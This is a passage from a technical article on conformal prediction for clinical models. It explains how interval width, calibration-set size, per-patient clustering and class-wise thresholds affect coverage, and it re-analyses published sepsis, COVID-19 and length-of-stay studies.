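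Whether 15.5 patients is narrow depends on how much arrivals vary without any forecast. During the test period, arrivals averaged 17.1 per hour, with a standard deviation of 6.7. If the counts were roughly bell-shaped, a 90% interval based only on those two numbers would be about 22 patients wide, so the model's interval is about 30% narrower. An auditor can make the same comparison for any system. An interval about as wide as the no-model one adds nothing to what the staff already know.

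The interval's width can also be compared with the staffing decision. Alenezi and colleagues divided the hours equally into low, medium and high demand. For bell-shaped counts, the medium band would run from about 14 to 20 arrivals. The 90% interval around a forecast of 17 runs from 9 to 25, which reaches all three bands, so a manager can't use it to choose among the three staffing levels. An interval narrow enough to stay inside the medium band would have coverage of only about 46%. Alenezi and colleagues say that the 90% interval gives planners a concrete range for setting staffing levels. Its upper end may serve that purpose, because a manager who can call in staff for 25 arrivals is ready for most hours.

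Conformal intervals are less useful for predicting the length of a hospital stay. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data*, Amiri Shahbazi, Baheri and Azadeh-Fard (2026) studied 61,538 admissions to 3,793 US hospitals. Their standard conformal interval at α = 0.05 was 16.3 days wide, while the median stay was 3 days and the middle half of stays lasted between 2 and 6 days. A patient with a predicted stay of 5 days would get an interval from about −3 to 13 days, or 0 to 13 after removing the impossible negative values. That range contains the whole middle half of stays and extends a week beyond it, so it is too wide to help plan bed use.

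The coverage figures do not show the problem. At targets of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, measured coverage was 80.0%, 90.0%, 95.0% and 99.1%. Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues also tested intervals from a Bayesian model, which were only 0.75 days wide but contained the true stay just 14.1% of the time. The conformal intervals are wide because a few patients stay for weeks, and with one fixed width every patient's interval has to allow for them. Other scores can give narrower intervals at the same α to patients whose stays are easier to predict.

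The cuffless wearable study directly reports how much wider blood pressure intervals must be for higher coverage. It used conformalized quantile regression, so its threshold is the margin added to each end of a range the model had already estimated. For daytime systolic pressure (the peak pressure in each heartbeat), the margin was 1.41 mmHg at α = 0.10 and 8.39 mmHg at α = 0.05, while measured coverage rose from 89.1% to 94.7%. The interval therefore widened by 14 mmHg for a 5.6-point gain in coverage, or about 2.5 mmHg per point. The study suggests that clinicians could use this ratio to decide whether higher coverage is worth the extra width.

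The ratio alone doesn't show how wide the interval was before the increase. The model's daytime errors had a standard deviation of 17.9 mmHg, so with Gaussian errors a 90% interval would be about 59 mmHg wide. Without the model, the interval would be about 66 mmHg wide, because the participants' systolic pressures had a standard deviation of 20 mmHg. By this estimate, the wearable narrows the interval by only about a tenth. A forecast of 125 mmHg would have an interval from about 96 to 154 mmHg, which includes both normal pressure and hypertension.

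Body temperature varies so little that even small errors matter. The model of Strickland and colleagues had a root mean square error of 0.29 °C. If the errors were Gaussian, the intervals would be about 0.6 °C wide at 68% confidence, 1.2 °C at 95% and 1.7 °C at 99.7%. All the temperatures in the data lay between 36.0 and 40.4 °C, so the widest interval would span about 40% of that range.

The system turns its intervals into alerts with four states. The "advisory" state covers 37.75 to 38 °C, which is less than half the width of even the 68% interval. The normal state covers 36.5 to 37.75 °C, so a 95% interval fits inside it only if the forecast is almost exactly in the middle. At a forecast of 37.5 °C, the 95% interval would reach past 38 °C. Strickland and colleagues demonstrate the alerts at 68% confidence, where the intervals are narrow enough to separate some of the states but miss the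 true temperature about one time in three.

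## How many calibration patients are needed

A hospital usually calibrates a system once and then uses the same threshold for many patients, so the coverage those patients get depends on which calibration set the hospital drew. Suppose 1,000 hospitals with identical patient populations each calibrated the same model on ten patients. Average coverage would be about 91%, but in roughly 200 of the hospitals the intervals would miss more than 15% of patients until someone recalibrated the model.

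### The distribution of coverage

To see where the figure of 200 comes from, give every forecast error a percentile, meaning the share of all future patients whose errors are smaller. A threshold of 16 mmHg covers the patients with errors up to 16 mmHg, so its coverage is simply the percentile of 16. If errors vary continuously, a randomly drawn patient's percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Calibrating on n patients therefore amounts to drawing n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the k-th smallest of them, where k is the rank used for the threshold. That number follows a *Beta distribution*, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1:

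coverage, given the calibration set ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

The probability that a calibration set gives low coverage follows from the binomial distribution. Coverage is below a level c exactly when at least k of the n calibration patients have percentiles below c, where k is the rank of the error used as the threshold. Each patient has a percentile below c with probability c. With n = 10 and α = 0.10, k = ⌈11 × 0.90⌉ = 10, so the threshold is the largest of the ten errors. Coverage is below 85% only if all ten patients fall below the 85th percentile, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%.

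| Calibration patients | Rank k | Distribution of coverage | Mean | Standard deviation (points) | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Beta(10, 1) | 90.9% | 8.3 | 19.7% |
| 50 | 46 | Beta(46, 5) | 90.2% | 4.1 | 11.2% |
| 200 | 181 | Beta(181, 20) | 90.0% | 2.1 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | Beta(901, 100) | 90.0% | 0.9 | about one in a million |

Mean coverage is k/(n+1), as the rank argument gives. The standard deviation is about √(α(1−α)/(n+2)), so halving it takes about four times as many patients. Neither formula depends on the model, so a better model doesn't make coverage steadier. With the 19 patients whose errors gave the threshold of 16 mmHg, the chance of coverage below 85% is 20%. This is no lower than with ten patients, because rounding up the rank gives the smaller set a slightly higher average coverage.

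Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%. But 48% of calibration sets of that size have coverage somewhat below the target. With larger sets, coverage falls short by less, but shortfalls remain common.

The Beta distribution requires a stronger assumption than the rank argument does. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the Beta result for patients drawn independently from one population, and warn that exchangeability between the calibration patients and one new patient isn't enough. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) describes a 2025 result that relaxes independence, showing that long-run coverage still follows the Beta distribution if the whole stream of future patients is exchangeable with the calibration set. A hospital whose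 case mix drifts satisfies neither condition.

### The tissue-image experiment

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on a diagnostic task, using a public collection of small image patches from stained slides of colon tissue. A model had to assign each patch to one of nine tissue types, two of them associated with colorectal cancer. They trained it on 10,000 patches and split the rest in two. They drew many separate calibration sets of 10, 50 or 200 patches from one part and used the other to measure the coverage each set produced at a target of 90%.

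Average coverage across the calibration sets was above 90% at every set size, as guaranteed in theory. But 19% of the sets of ten patches had coverage below 85%, close to the 19.7% expected from the Beta distribution. The smallest size at which no set had coverage below 85% was 200 patches.

Kladny and colleagues argue that the usual coverage guarantee assumes a workflow that clinics don't follow. To observe the guaranteed coverage directly, a hospital would have to repeatedly draw a fresh calibration set and treat some patients, then average the results. They consider such frequent recalibration infeasible in clinical practice. They worry that advertising the guarantee as valid for any sample size will encourage clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are far too small.

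They also say that the known guarantees for a fixed calibration set become useful only when the set is very large. That depends on how large a shortfall in coverage a hospital can tolerate. The formula they quote, which is the same coin-toss calculation as above, gives 98.5% certainty that coverage is at least 85% with 200 patients. Being 95% certain that coverage is at least 89% takes about 2,500 patients, which few units could collect.

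Coverage would probably vary more than it did in the experiment if a hospital calibrated on a few patients' slides and then made predictions for new patients. Patches from one slide resemble each other, and a random division can put some in the calibration set and others in the test set.

### Guarantees for the calibration set in hand

Kladny and colleagues acknowledge that their criticism doesn't generally apply to several related methods, including PAC confidence sets and risk-controlling prediction sets. These methods limit the chance that a single calibrated system falls short of its target. For split conformal prediction, the simplest way to get such a guarantee is to use a higher rank. Zwart's *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) gives a rule for this called the Small-Sample Beta Correction. The user chooses α and δ, the accepted chance of drawing a calibration set whose coverage is below 1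 − α. The rule takes the lowest rank that keeps this chance at or below δ.

The next table applies it with α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10. The last two columns compare median thresholds under the standard and corrected ranks.

| Calibration patients | Standard rank | Corrected rank | Extra width, Gaussian errors | Extra width, Laplace errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | none | – | – |
| 50 | 46 | 49 | 27% | 43% |
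| 200 | 181 | 186 | 8% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 913 | 4% | 6% |

With Gaussian errors, a blood-pressure interval 32 mmHg wide would grow to about 41 mmHg with 50 calibration patients, 35 with 200 and 33 with 1,000. Ten patients are too few for any rank to work, because even using the largest of the ten errors as the threshold gives coverage below 90% in 35% of calibration sets. Zwart shows that a finite threshold exists only if α is greater than 1 − δ^(1/n). For α = δ = 0.10, this requires at least 22 patients, compared with 9 for the ordinary guarantee.

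Zwart also ran simulations that calibrated on 100 cases and then counted how many of the next 100 outcomes fell inside their prediction intervals. Coverage in those 100 was below 90% in 41% of runs with the standard rank and in 9.6% with the corrected one. Coverage also varies by chance in a sample this small, so an auditor who finds that 87 of 100 intervals contain the outcome can't conclude that the calibration was bad.

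For yes-or-no outcomes, the corrected rank leaves more cases undecided. On 12 tests of whether chemicals are toxic, Zwart's prediction sets held 1.41 outcomes on average with the standard rank and 1.54 with the corrected one. If few sets were empty, the share of undecided cases rose from about 41% to 54%. A general-purpose statistical bound that gives the same kind of guarantee raised the average to 1.78, so a hospital that wants this protection should calculate the correction from the Beta distribution instead. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues developed a similar guarantee for engineering models and released software that works with common conformal prediction libraries.

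### Count patients, not hours

An ICU calibration set can contain far fewer independent errors than records because errors on the same patient tend to be similar. The standard correction for clustered samples divides the number of records by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of records per patient and ρ is the correlation between misses in the same patient. If ρ is 0.3, 2,000 errors from 20 patients with 100 hourly forecasts each are equivalent to about 65 independent errors, and the standard deviation of coverage is 3.7 percentage points instead of 0.7. Adding more hours from the same 20 patients would never raise the number of equivalent independent errors above 67.

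Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026), in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, met this problem in radiotherapy. Their model predicts the radiation dose at every point of a three-dimensional grid over a patient with head or neck cancer. They point out that pooling the errors from all points and all patients loses the conformal guarantee, since only the patients are exchangeable. They therefore reduced each patient to a single score in two ways:

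- The largest error anywhere in the patient. The intervals then contain the true dose at every point at once for at least 1 − α of patients, but they were very wide.
- A chosen percentile of the patient's errors. The intervals then contain the true dose at, say, 90% of the points or more for at least 1 − α of patients. They were much narrower, but they allow some points to miss.

The same two scores would work for hourly forecasts of a patient's blood pressure. The better choice for a unit depends on whether a single missed hour matters.

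Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep all the records but give every patient the same total weight, so a patient who stayed for 30 days counts no more than one who stayed for two. With K calibration patients, each of a patient's N records gets weight 1/((K+1)N), and the remaining weight of 1/(K+1) goes to an infinite error, which stands in for the new patient. Coverage for one record from a new patient is at least 1 − α, and if no two patients have equal scores it is at most 1 − α + 2/(K+1). Both the excess coverage and the smallest usable α depend on the number of patients, not on the number of records per patient.

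Another option is to take one error per patient, from the forecast made at the same point in each stay, such as six hours after admission. *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments* (2022) argues that whole time series can reasonably be treated as exchangeable across subjects even though the values within each series depend strongly on one another. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (2026) similarly combines each person's cough recordings into one prediction before calibrating, because each person has one diagnosis.

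### When deaths set the limit

Some systems use a separate threshold for each outcome class, so that patients who die get their own coverage target. The n in every formula above is then the number of calibration patients in that class. At α = 0.10, a finite threshold for deaths requires at least nine deaths in the calibration set, regardless of the number of survivors.

In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 123 patients with lung cancer, 28 of whom died within two years. Their system clears a patient without human review only if the prediction set contains survival alone. With eight or fewer deaths in the calibration set, the threshold for death is infinite, so every prediction set contains death and the system cannot clear anyone.

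With 31 calibration patients, the usual allocation in the study, 77% of random splits had eight deaths or fewer, and staff had to review 95% of patients on average. With 61, only 1% of splits had so few deaths, but staff still had to review 85% of patients, and only 31 patients remained for testing. Using a single threshold for everyone cut reviews to about 42%, but the system then cleared about 40% of the patients who went on to die. Li and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor is the number of deaths, since the same 28 must be used to adjust the model to the new population, calibrate it and test it. They calculate that, with a death rate of 22.8%, a hospital needs 55 calibration patients for a 90% chance of at least nine deaths, and 72 for a 99% chance.

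At a 90% coverage target, the calibration set needs at least nine deaths for the threshold among dying patients to be finite. With exactly nine, the threshold is the largest of their scores, and the chance that coverage among dying patients is below 85% is 0.85⁹, or 23%.

### A procedure for choosing n

1. Choose α, the largest shortfall Δ that would be tolerable, and the accepted risk δ of a larger one. A unit might want 90% coverage and accept a 5% risk of getting less than 85%, so that α = 0.10, Δ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05.
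2. Find a starting value for n. For δ = 0.05 it is 2.7 × α(1−α)/Δ², which gives 97 here.
3. Compute the rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the probability of at most n − k successes in n trials with success probability α + Δ. This is the exact chance of too large a shortfall. Raise n until it stays below δ, allowing for small jumps as the rank rounds up.
4. Count each patient once, whatever the number of hours or recordings.
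5. If each outcome has its own threshold, apply n to the rarer outcome. Divide it by the event rate and add a margin, because the number of events will vary.

For α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the third step gives these sizes. The last two columns show how many patients are needed in total for a 95% chance of including enough deaths when deaths have their own threshold.

| Lowest acceptable coverage | Independent patients needed | Total if 10% die | Total if 5% die |
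|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | about 110 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 87% | about 300 | 3,300 | 6,600 |
| 88% | about 650 | 6,900 | 13,900 |
| 89% | about 2,500 | 25,800 | 51,700 |

A hospital that can't wait for 110 deaths can use a higher rank instead. With 60 deaths in the calibration set, the standard rank is 55, and coverage among patients who die has a 9.7% chance of being below 85%. Using the 56th score lowers that chance to 4.2%, which meets the 5% limit but raises the threshold slightly.

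## Yes-or-no outcomes and undecided cases

For a yes-or-no outcome such as death or survival, conformal prediction gives a prediction set instead of an interval. It computes a conformal p-value for each outcome and keeps those with a p-value above α, so the set can hold one outcome, both or neither. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality*, give the example of a patient with a p-value of 0.37 for survival and 0.08 for death. At α = 0.40 the set is empty, at 0.15 it holds only survival, and at 0.05 it holds both.

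Lowering α can only add outcomes to a set, so it eventually makes every patient an undecided case. With yes-or-no outcomes, a lower error rate therefore means more undecided cases rather than wider intervals. A set with both outcomes always contains the true one, but it gives the clinician no information, since every patient either dies or survives. With more than two possible outcomes, a larger set can still help. *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* predicts one of three courses (rapid death, persistent illness or recovery), and a set containing the first two still rules out recovery.

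### Two cutoffs on the predicted risk

Most clinical models predict a risk, and the usual nonconformity score for an outcome is 1 minus its predicted probability. A patient with a predicted 20% risk of death has a score of 0.80 for death and 0.20 for survival.

Suppose a hospital has 19 calibration patients who died and 19 who survived, and computes a separate threshold for each group. With α = 0.10, each threshold is the second-largest of that group's 19 scores, as in the blood-pressure example. A patient who died has a large score if the model predicted a low risk, so the threshold for deaths is the score of the patient with the second-lowest predicted risk. For survivors, it is the score of the patient with the second-highest predicted risk.

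Let the six lowest predicted risks among the deaths be 6%, 12%, 18%, 25%, 31% and 38%, and the six highest among the survivors be 71%, 45%, 41%, 37%, 33% and 30% (invented figures). New patients then get these sets, depending on their predicted risk:

| α | Survival only | Both | Neither | Death only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 6% | 6% to 71% | – | above 71% |
| 0.10 | below 12% | 12% to 45% | – | above 45% |
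| 0.30 | up to 30% | – | between 30% and 38% | 38% or more |

The method places two cutoffs on the predicted risk, and patients between them are undecided. Lowering α from 0.10 to 0.05 widens the undecided band from 33 to 65 percentage points. Raising α moves the cutoffs together until they cross, after which patients between them get an empty set. One system therefore can't produce both undecided cases and empty sets at the same α.

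Yang and colleagues write that an empty set typically means the patient differs from those in the training data. But with this score, it means only that the patient's risk is intermediate and α is large. Their interpretation can hold for other scores. In one experiment in *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) used a score based on the distance to the nearest earlier case with the same outcome. With that score, an empty set does mean that the new case is far from all earlier ones.

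### Why deaths need their own threshold

If the hospital computes one threshold from all its calibration patients, survivors will largely determine it because they far outnumber the patients who died. Most survivors have low predicted risks and therefore low scores. If the shared threshold is 0.30, for example, a prediction set includes "death" only when the predicted risk is at least 70%, and many patients who die have lower predicted risks.

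Overall coverage can't reveal the problem. Let π be the share of patients who die, and let c_D and c_S be the coverage among deaths and survivors. If overall coverage is exactly 1 − α, then π·c_D + (1 − π)·c_S = 1 − α, which rearranges to

(1 − α) − c_D = [(1 − π)/π] · [c_S − (1 − α)]

If overall coverage equals the target, the shortfall in coverage among patients who die equals the surplus among survivors times the ratio of survivors to deaths. With a 90% target and 16.5% mortality, that ratio is about 5, so 96% coverage among survivors implies only about 60% among deaths. If fewer than 10% of patients die, a system can miss every death and still meet the 90% target.

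Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, derive this relation and test it on drug-screening data with a 90% coverage target. Where the rare class made up 46% of the compounds, a shared threshold covered 89.4% of it. At 23%, 16% and 8%, coverage of the rare class fell to 64.8%, 38.9% and 4.2%. Overall coverage for the 23% dataset was still 90.2%, so checking only that figure would have missed the problem. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports the same pattern in images of skin lesions, where coverage was too high for common moles and too low for melanomas, although the overall guarantee held.

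*Calibration by class* gives each outcome its own threshold, computed only from calibration patients with that outcome, as in the example with 19 deaths and 19 survivors. The rank argument then applies within each class, so at least 90% of the patients who die will have "death" in their prediction sets, on average over calibration sets. The method is also called *Mondrian*, *classwise* or *label-conditional* conformal prediction, which *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) treats as the same procedure.

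Calibrating each class separately protects the rare class but leaves more cases undecided. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) compared this method with a shared threshold on 15 datasets, including hospital readmissions and mammograms. At a 90% target, the shared threshold covered 30.5% of the rare class on average, and calibration by class covered 92.2%. Calibration by class also raised the share of cases without a single answer from 12.5% to 38.3%. The shared threshold failed with all seven types of model they tried.

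A shared threshold can also fail when deaths are not rare. Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, asked GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, to predict death in hospital from the first 24 hours of ICU notes. They used a balanced sample of patients with acute kidney failure, half of whom had died. The model predicted death for most patients, including 87% of the survivors. Overall coverage was 90.4%, but it was 99.7% among deaths and 81.1% among survivors, and 67.1% of cases were undecided. Coverage falls in the class the model predicts badly, which need not be the rarer one.

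A single answer can also be unreliable. About 20.1% of the survivors got a single answer, and about 94% of those answers were wrong, since the prediction sets missed the true outcome for 18.9% of survivors and no set was empty.

### Predicting death from sepsis

Yang and colleagues used calibration by class to predict whether patients with sepsis would die in hospital. Their data came from MIMIC-IV, a database of ICU patients treated at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Of 20,933 adults with sepsis, 3,457 (16.5%) died. The researchers excluded patients who left the ICU within 24 hours or had more than 30% of their data missing.

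The model used 103 features from the first day in the ICU, including vital signs, laboratory results, urine output, drugs that raise blood pressure and standard severity scores. It was built with gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Yang and colleagues trained it on 13,397 patients, calibrated it on 3,349 and tested it on the remaining 4,187. They also tested it on 10,362 patients from eICU, a database covering 208 US hospitals, and 17.0% of these patients died.

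The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. It was 0.858 on the Boston test patients and 0.800 on eICU. The severity score APS III alone reached 0.757 on the Boston patients.

The next table gives the number of patients with a wrong single answer, a right single answer and an undecided set. There were no empty sets.

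| Data | Confidence | Survivors: wrong / right / undecided | Deaths: wrong / right / undecided | Errors, all patients | Undecided, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 85% | 502 / 2,390 / 604 | 109 / 470 / 112 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| MIMIC-IV | 90% | 361 / 2,123 / 1,012 | 77 / 397 / 217 | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| MIMIC-IV | 95% | 182 / 1,598 / 1,716 | 28 / 306 / 357 | 5.0% | 49.5% |
| MIMIC-IV | 99% | 43 / 868 / 2,585 | 1 / 145 / 545 | 1.1% | 74.8% |
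| eICU | 85% | 1,454 / 5,171 / 1,980 | 322 / 1,018 / 417 | 17.1% | 23.1% |
| eICU | 90% | 997 / 4,285 / 3,323 | 224 / 852 / 681 | 11.8% | 38.6% |
| eICU | 95% | 461 / 2,704 / 5,440 | 80 / 616 / 1,061 | 5.2% | 62.7% |
| eICU | 99% | 81 / 999 / 7,525 | 13 / 263 / 1,481 | 0.9% | 86.9% |

The published results label the 99% rows "99.9%", which is almost certainly a misprint. Of the 3,496 Boston survivors, about 35 should get a wrong answer at 99% confidence and only 3 or 4 at 99.9%, but 43 did. The calibration set was also too small for 99.9% confidence, because it held about 550 deaths and a finite threshold at α = 0.001 needs at least 999. With fewer, the threshold would be infinite and no patient could get "survival" as the only answer, yet 868 survivors did.

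On the Boston patients at 90% confidence, error rates were 10.3% for survivors and 11.1% for patients who died. Both are close to the 10% target and within the chance variation expected from samples of this size. Yang and colleagues had also used the calibration patients to tune the model's settings, which breaks the rule that the model must be final before calibration, but any harm appears to have been small.

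Lowering α from 0.10 to 0.05 prevented 228 errors on the Boston patients but left 844 more cases undecided. Each avoided error therefore required more extra reviews than when α was lowered from 0.15 to 0.10. On eICU, where patients and records differ from those in Boston, the system left a larger share of cases undecided at every significance level.

### How often a single answer is right

The guarantee groups patients by what later happens to them. It limits how many of the patients who die get "survival" alone, and how many of the survivors get "death" alone. The clinician sees the set before the outcome, and needs to know how often a set that holds only "death" turns out to be right. Yang and colleagues don't report this, but their counts give it:

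| Data | Confidence | Single answers | Wrong among them | "Death" answers right | "Survival" answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 85% | 3,471 | 17.6% | 48.4% | 95.6% |
| MIMIC-IV | 90% | 2,958 | 14.8% | 52.4% | 96.5% |
| MIMIC-IV | 95% | 2,114 | 9.9% | 62.7% | 98.3% |
| MIMIC-IV | 99% | 1,057 | 4.2% | 77.1% | 99.9% |
| eICU | 85% | 7,965 | 22.3% | 41.2% | 94.1% |
| eICU | 90% | 6,358 | 19.2% | 46.1% | 95.0% |
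| eICU | 95% | 3,861 | 14.0% | 57.2% | 97.1% |
| eICU | 99% | 1,356 | 6.9% | 76.5% | 98.7% |

At 90% confidence, nearly half of the "death" answers on the Boston patients were wrong. Survivors outnumber deaths by five to one, so the 10.3% of survivors wrongly given a "death" answer (361 patients) are almost as many as the 57.5% of deaths correctly given one (397). The "survival" answers were right much more often, but answering "survival" for every patient would have been right 83.5% of the time.

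A "death" answer still raises the chance of death from 16.5% to 52%. That may be enough reason to see the patient first, but not to tell a family that the system is 90% confident the patient will die.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove a formula for the overall error rate among single answers. An empty set is always a miss and a set with both outcomes never is, so all other misses are wrong single answers. This gives

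α = (share of empty sets) + (share of single answers) × (error rate among single answers)

and therefore

error rate among single answers = (α − share of empty sets) / (share of single answers)

For the Boston patients at 90% confidence, 70.6% got a single answer and none got an empty set, so the formula gives an expected error rate of 0.10/0.706, or 14.2%, among those with a single answer. The observed rate was 14.8%. A hospital can calculate the expected rate before it knows any outcomes, because it only has to count the single-answer and empty sets.

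The formula is exact only for a version of the method that keeps learning from each new outcome. If a system is calibrated only once, any shortfall in its coverage makes the formula's estimate too low. On eICU, the formula gives an error rate of 16.3%, but the observed rate was 19.2% because 11.8% of the sets missed the true outcome instead of 10%. The formula also gives a single rate for "death" and "survival" answers combined, although "death" answers are wrong far more often.

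Some error rates can't be reached without deferring too many cases. On data about whether chemicals biodegrade, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that no value of α gave a single answer for more than about 40% of cases. Lowering α from the value that reached this maximum produced more undecided cases, and raising it produced more empty sets. Two values of α can therefore defer the same number of cases, and the smaller one has the lower error rate.

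### The comparison with an ordinary model

In their abstract, Yang and colleagues report 438 errors (10.5%) with conformal prediction and 1,449 (34.6%) without it. On eICU, the error rates are 11.8% and 43.8%. In this comparison, the ordinary model cannot defer, so it must predict "death" or "survival" for every patient. Yang and colleagues set its cutoff so that it missed the same 77 deaths as the conformal system.

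The ordinary model wrongly predicted death for 1,372 survivors and the conformal system for 361. The difference, 1,011, nearly equals the 1,012 survivors the conformal system left undecided. On eICU, the difference was 3,319 and the number of undecided survivors was 3,323. For deaths, the counts match exactly. In Boston, the ordinary model correctly predicted 614 deaths, while the conformal system correctly predicted 397 and left 217 undecided, also a total of 614.

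If the ordinary model misses the same 77 deaths as the conformal system, its cutoff equals the lower of the conformal system's two cutoffs. Both systems predict survival below that cutoff. Above it, the ordinary model always predicts death, while the conformal system predicts death only above its upper cutoff and defers the patients in between. Both systems rank patients identically, so the conformal system makes fewer errors only because deferred patients are not counted as errors.

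The 34.6% error rate is also a weak benchmark. Predicting survival for everyone would be wrong for only 16.5% of the Boston patients, though it would miss every death. A cutoff chosen to miss few deaths produces many false alarms, which raises the error rate when both kinds of mistake count equally.

The benefit to a hospital therefore depends on how accurately clinicians predict outcomes for the 1,229 deferred patients. The study was retrospective, so no clinician reviewed them. If clinicians were right for all of them, the total would stay at 438 errors. If they were right for 80%, they would add about 246 errors, bringing the total to 684, or 16.3%.

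The 1,229 undecided patients are also hard to judge from the same data. Of these, 17.7% died, close to the 16.5% for the whole group. The survivors and the patients who died had nearly the same median APS III score (55 and 58) and the same median lowest lactate (1.4 mmol/L). Among patients with a single, correct prediction, the median APS III score was 39 for survivors and 78 for those who died. Yang and colleagues conclude that reviewers would need new information about the undecided patients.

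They also argue that the flags identify patients who merit review, because undecided survivors stayed longer in the ICU than survivors whom the system had correctly cleared. In Boston, the median stay was 89 hours compared with 55. New kidney injury was only slightly more common among the undecided survivors, at 22.4% compared with 20.2%, and chance could explain a difference that small in a sample of that size. On eICU the rates were 24.0% and 20.4%, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

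Deferral can still be useful. An ordinary model gives the same "death" label to a patient just above its cutoff and to one at very high risk, and staff who see 1,372 false alarms may stop responding to them. A team could get the same three groups by placing two cutoffs by hand, but conformal calibration adds a rule for choosing the cutoffs, with a known error rate in each outcome class.

### Guarantees for the patients staff act on

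A hospital that wants to limit wrong "death" answers needs a different guarantee, one that covers the patients for whom the system gives that answer. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026), from a biomedical informatics group at Harvard, presents a method called StratCP that provides one. It works in two stages:

1. For a given action, such as declaring that a tumor has a certain mutation, the method computes a conformal p-value for each new patient from calibration patients with known outcomes. It then selects patients so that the expected share of wrong calls among them, the *false discovery rate*, stays below a chosen budget.
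2. It gives the remaining patients prediction sets. Since these patients are harder than average, it calibrates only on patients whom the same rule would also have deferred.

The tests used images of eyes and brain tumors. In predicting a mutation in the IDH gene, which helps to classify brain tumors, 9.6% of calls were wrong with ordinary conformal prediction and 4.6% with StratCP, against a limit of 5%. In a task with 39 eye conditions, both methods stayed within the limit, but StratCP allowed action on about 119 patients, compared with about 98 for ordinary conformal prediction.

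Such a guarantee can't make up for a weak model. In the sepsis study, only 188 of the 4,187 Boston patients got a "death" answer at 99% confidence, and 23% of those answers were still wrong. With a 5% limit on wrong "death" answers, the model would probably flag very few patients, or none.

### Red, yellow and green

Yang and colleagues propose showing the three kinds of set as traffic lights, with red for "death" alone, green for "survival" alone and yellow for undecided cases. At 90% confidence, 758 of the Boston patients would be red, 2,200 green and 1,229 yellow. Of the patients who died, 11% would be green, so staff could not safely stop watching the green group.

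Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A tri-light warning system for hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, use the same colors to sort patients by whether they will need intensive care within 28 days. Their models combine chest scans, medical records and laboratory results. The researchers developed the models on 1,451 patients from 17 Chinese hospitals, 39 of whom needed intensive care, and tuned them on 662 patients from nine other centers. They then tested the models on 1,263 patients from a field hospital in Wuhan, 262 of whom needed intensive care, and on 544 patients with the later Delta and Omicron variants, 11 of whom did. The best areas under the curve were 0.77 at the field hospital and 0.85 for the variants.

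The colors depend on *credibility*, which is the larger of a patient's two p-values. Patients with credibility above a threshold are red or green according to the more likely outcome, and those below it are yellow. The patient in Yang and colleagues' example has p-values of 0.37 and 0.08, so the credibility is 0.37, and the patient would be green at the threshold of 0.3 that Xu and colleagues suggest.

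Yellow therefore means different things in the two systems. In the sepsis system, it means that both outcomes remain plausible, whereas in the COVID-19 system it means that neither outcome fits well, which corresponds to an empty set at α = 0.3. With two outcomes, the COVID-19 score reduces to 1 minus the predicted probability, so yellow patients are those with a predicted risk near 50%. Lowering α gives the sepsis system more yellow patients, while lowering the credibility threshold gives the COVID-19 system fewer, so staff who moved from one system to the other could easily adjust the setting in the wrong direction.

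At the field hospital, Xu and colleagues found that correct predictions had higher average credibility than false alarms or missed cases. Raising the threshold left fewer patients in the red and green groups but separated the two groups more accurately. However, they computed the p-values from the same patients they had trained the model on, whose scores tend to be too small. The threshold of 0.3 therefore sorts patients by reliability but doesn't guarantee any error rate.

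Sorting patients into three groups also hides differences among the yellow patients, whose predicted risks can range widely. The coronary study, *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, keeps the predicted risk alongside the prediction set, which gives four groups: high or low risk, each with high or low certainty. It combined 15 random calibration splits by majority vote. On 60 test patients, coverage was 96.7% against a 90% target. Of the 41 patients who got a single answer, 39 got the right one. With so few patients, the true share of single answers that are right could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%.

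## Choosing the significance level

Clinical studies usually set α at 0.05 or 0.10, but nothing in conformal prediction favors those values. The rank argument holds at any α, and *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* leaves the choice to the doctors. Some researchers who chose α for a purpose used higher values. The study of patient selection for sepsis trials used 0.15 and 0.25. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026), which tests a system that helps clinicians read radiographs, compares several candidate levels and reports results at 0.45.

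If a hospital can say how many extra reviews it would accept to avoid one wrong answer, it can work out a suitable significance level α from its own data.

### The price of an avoided error

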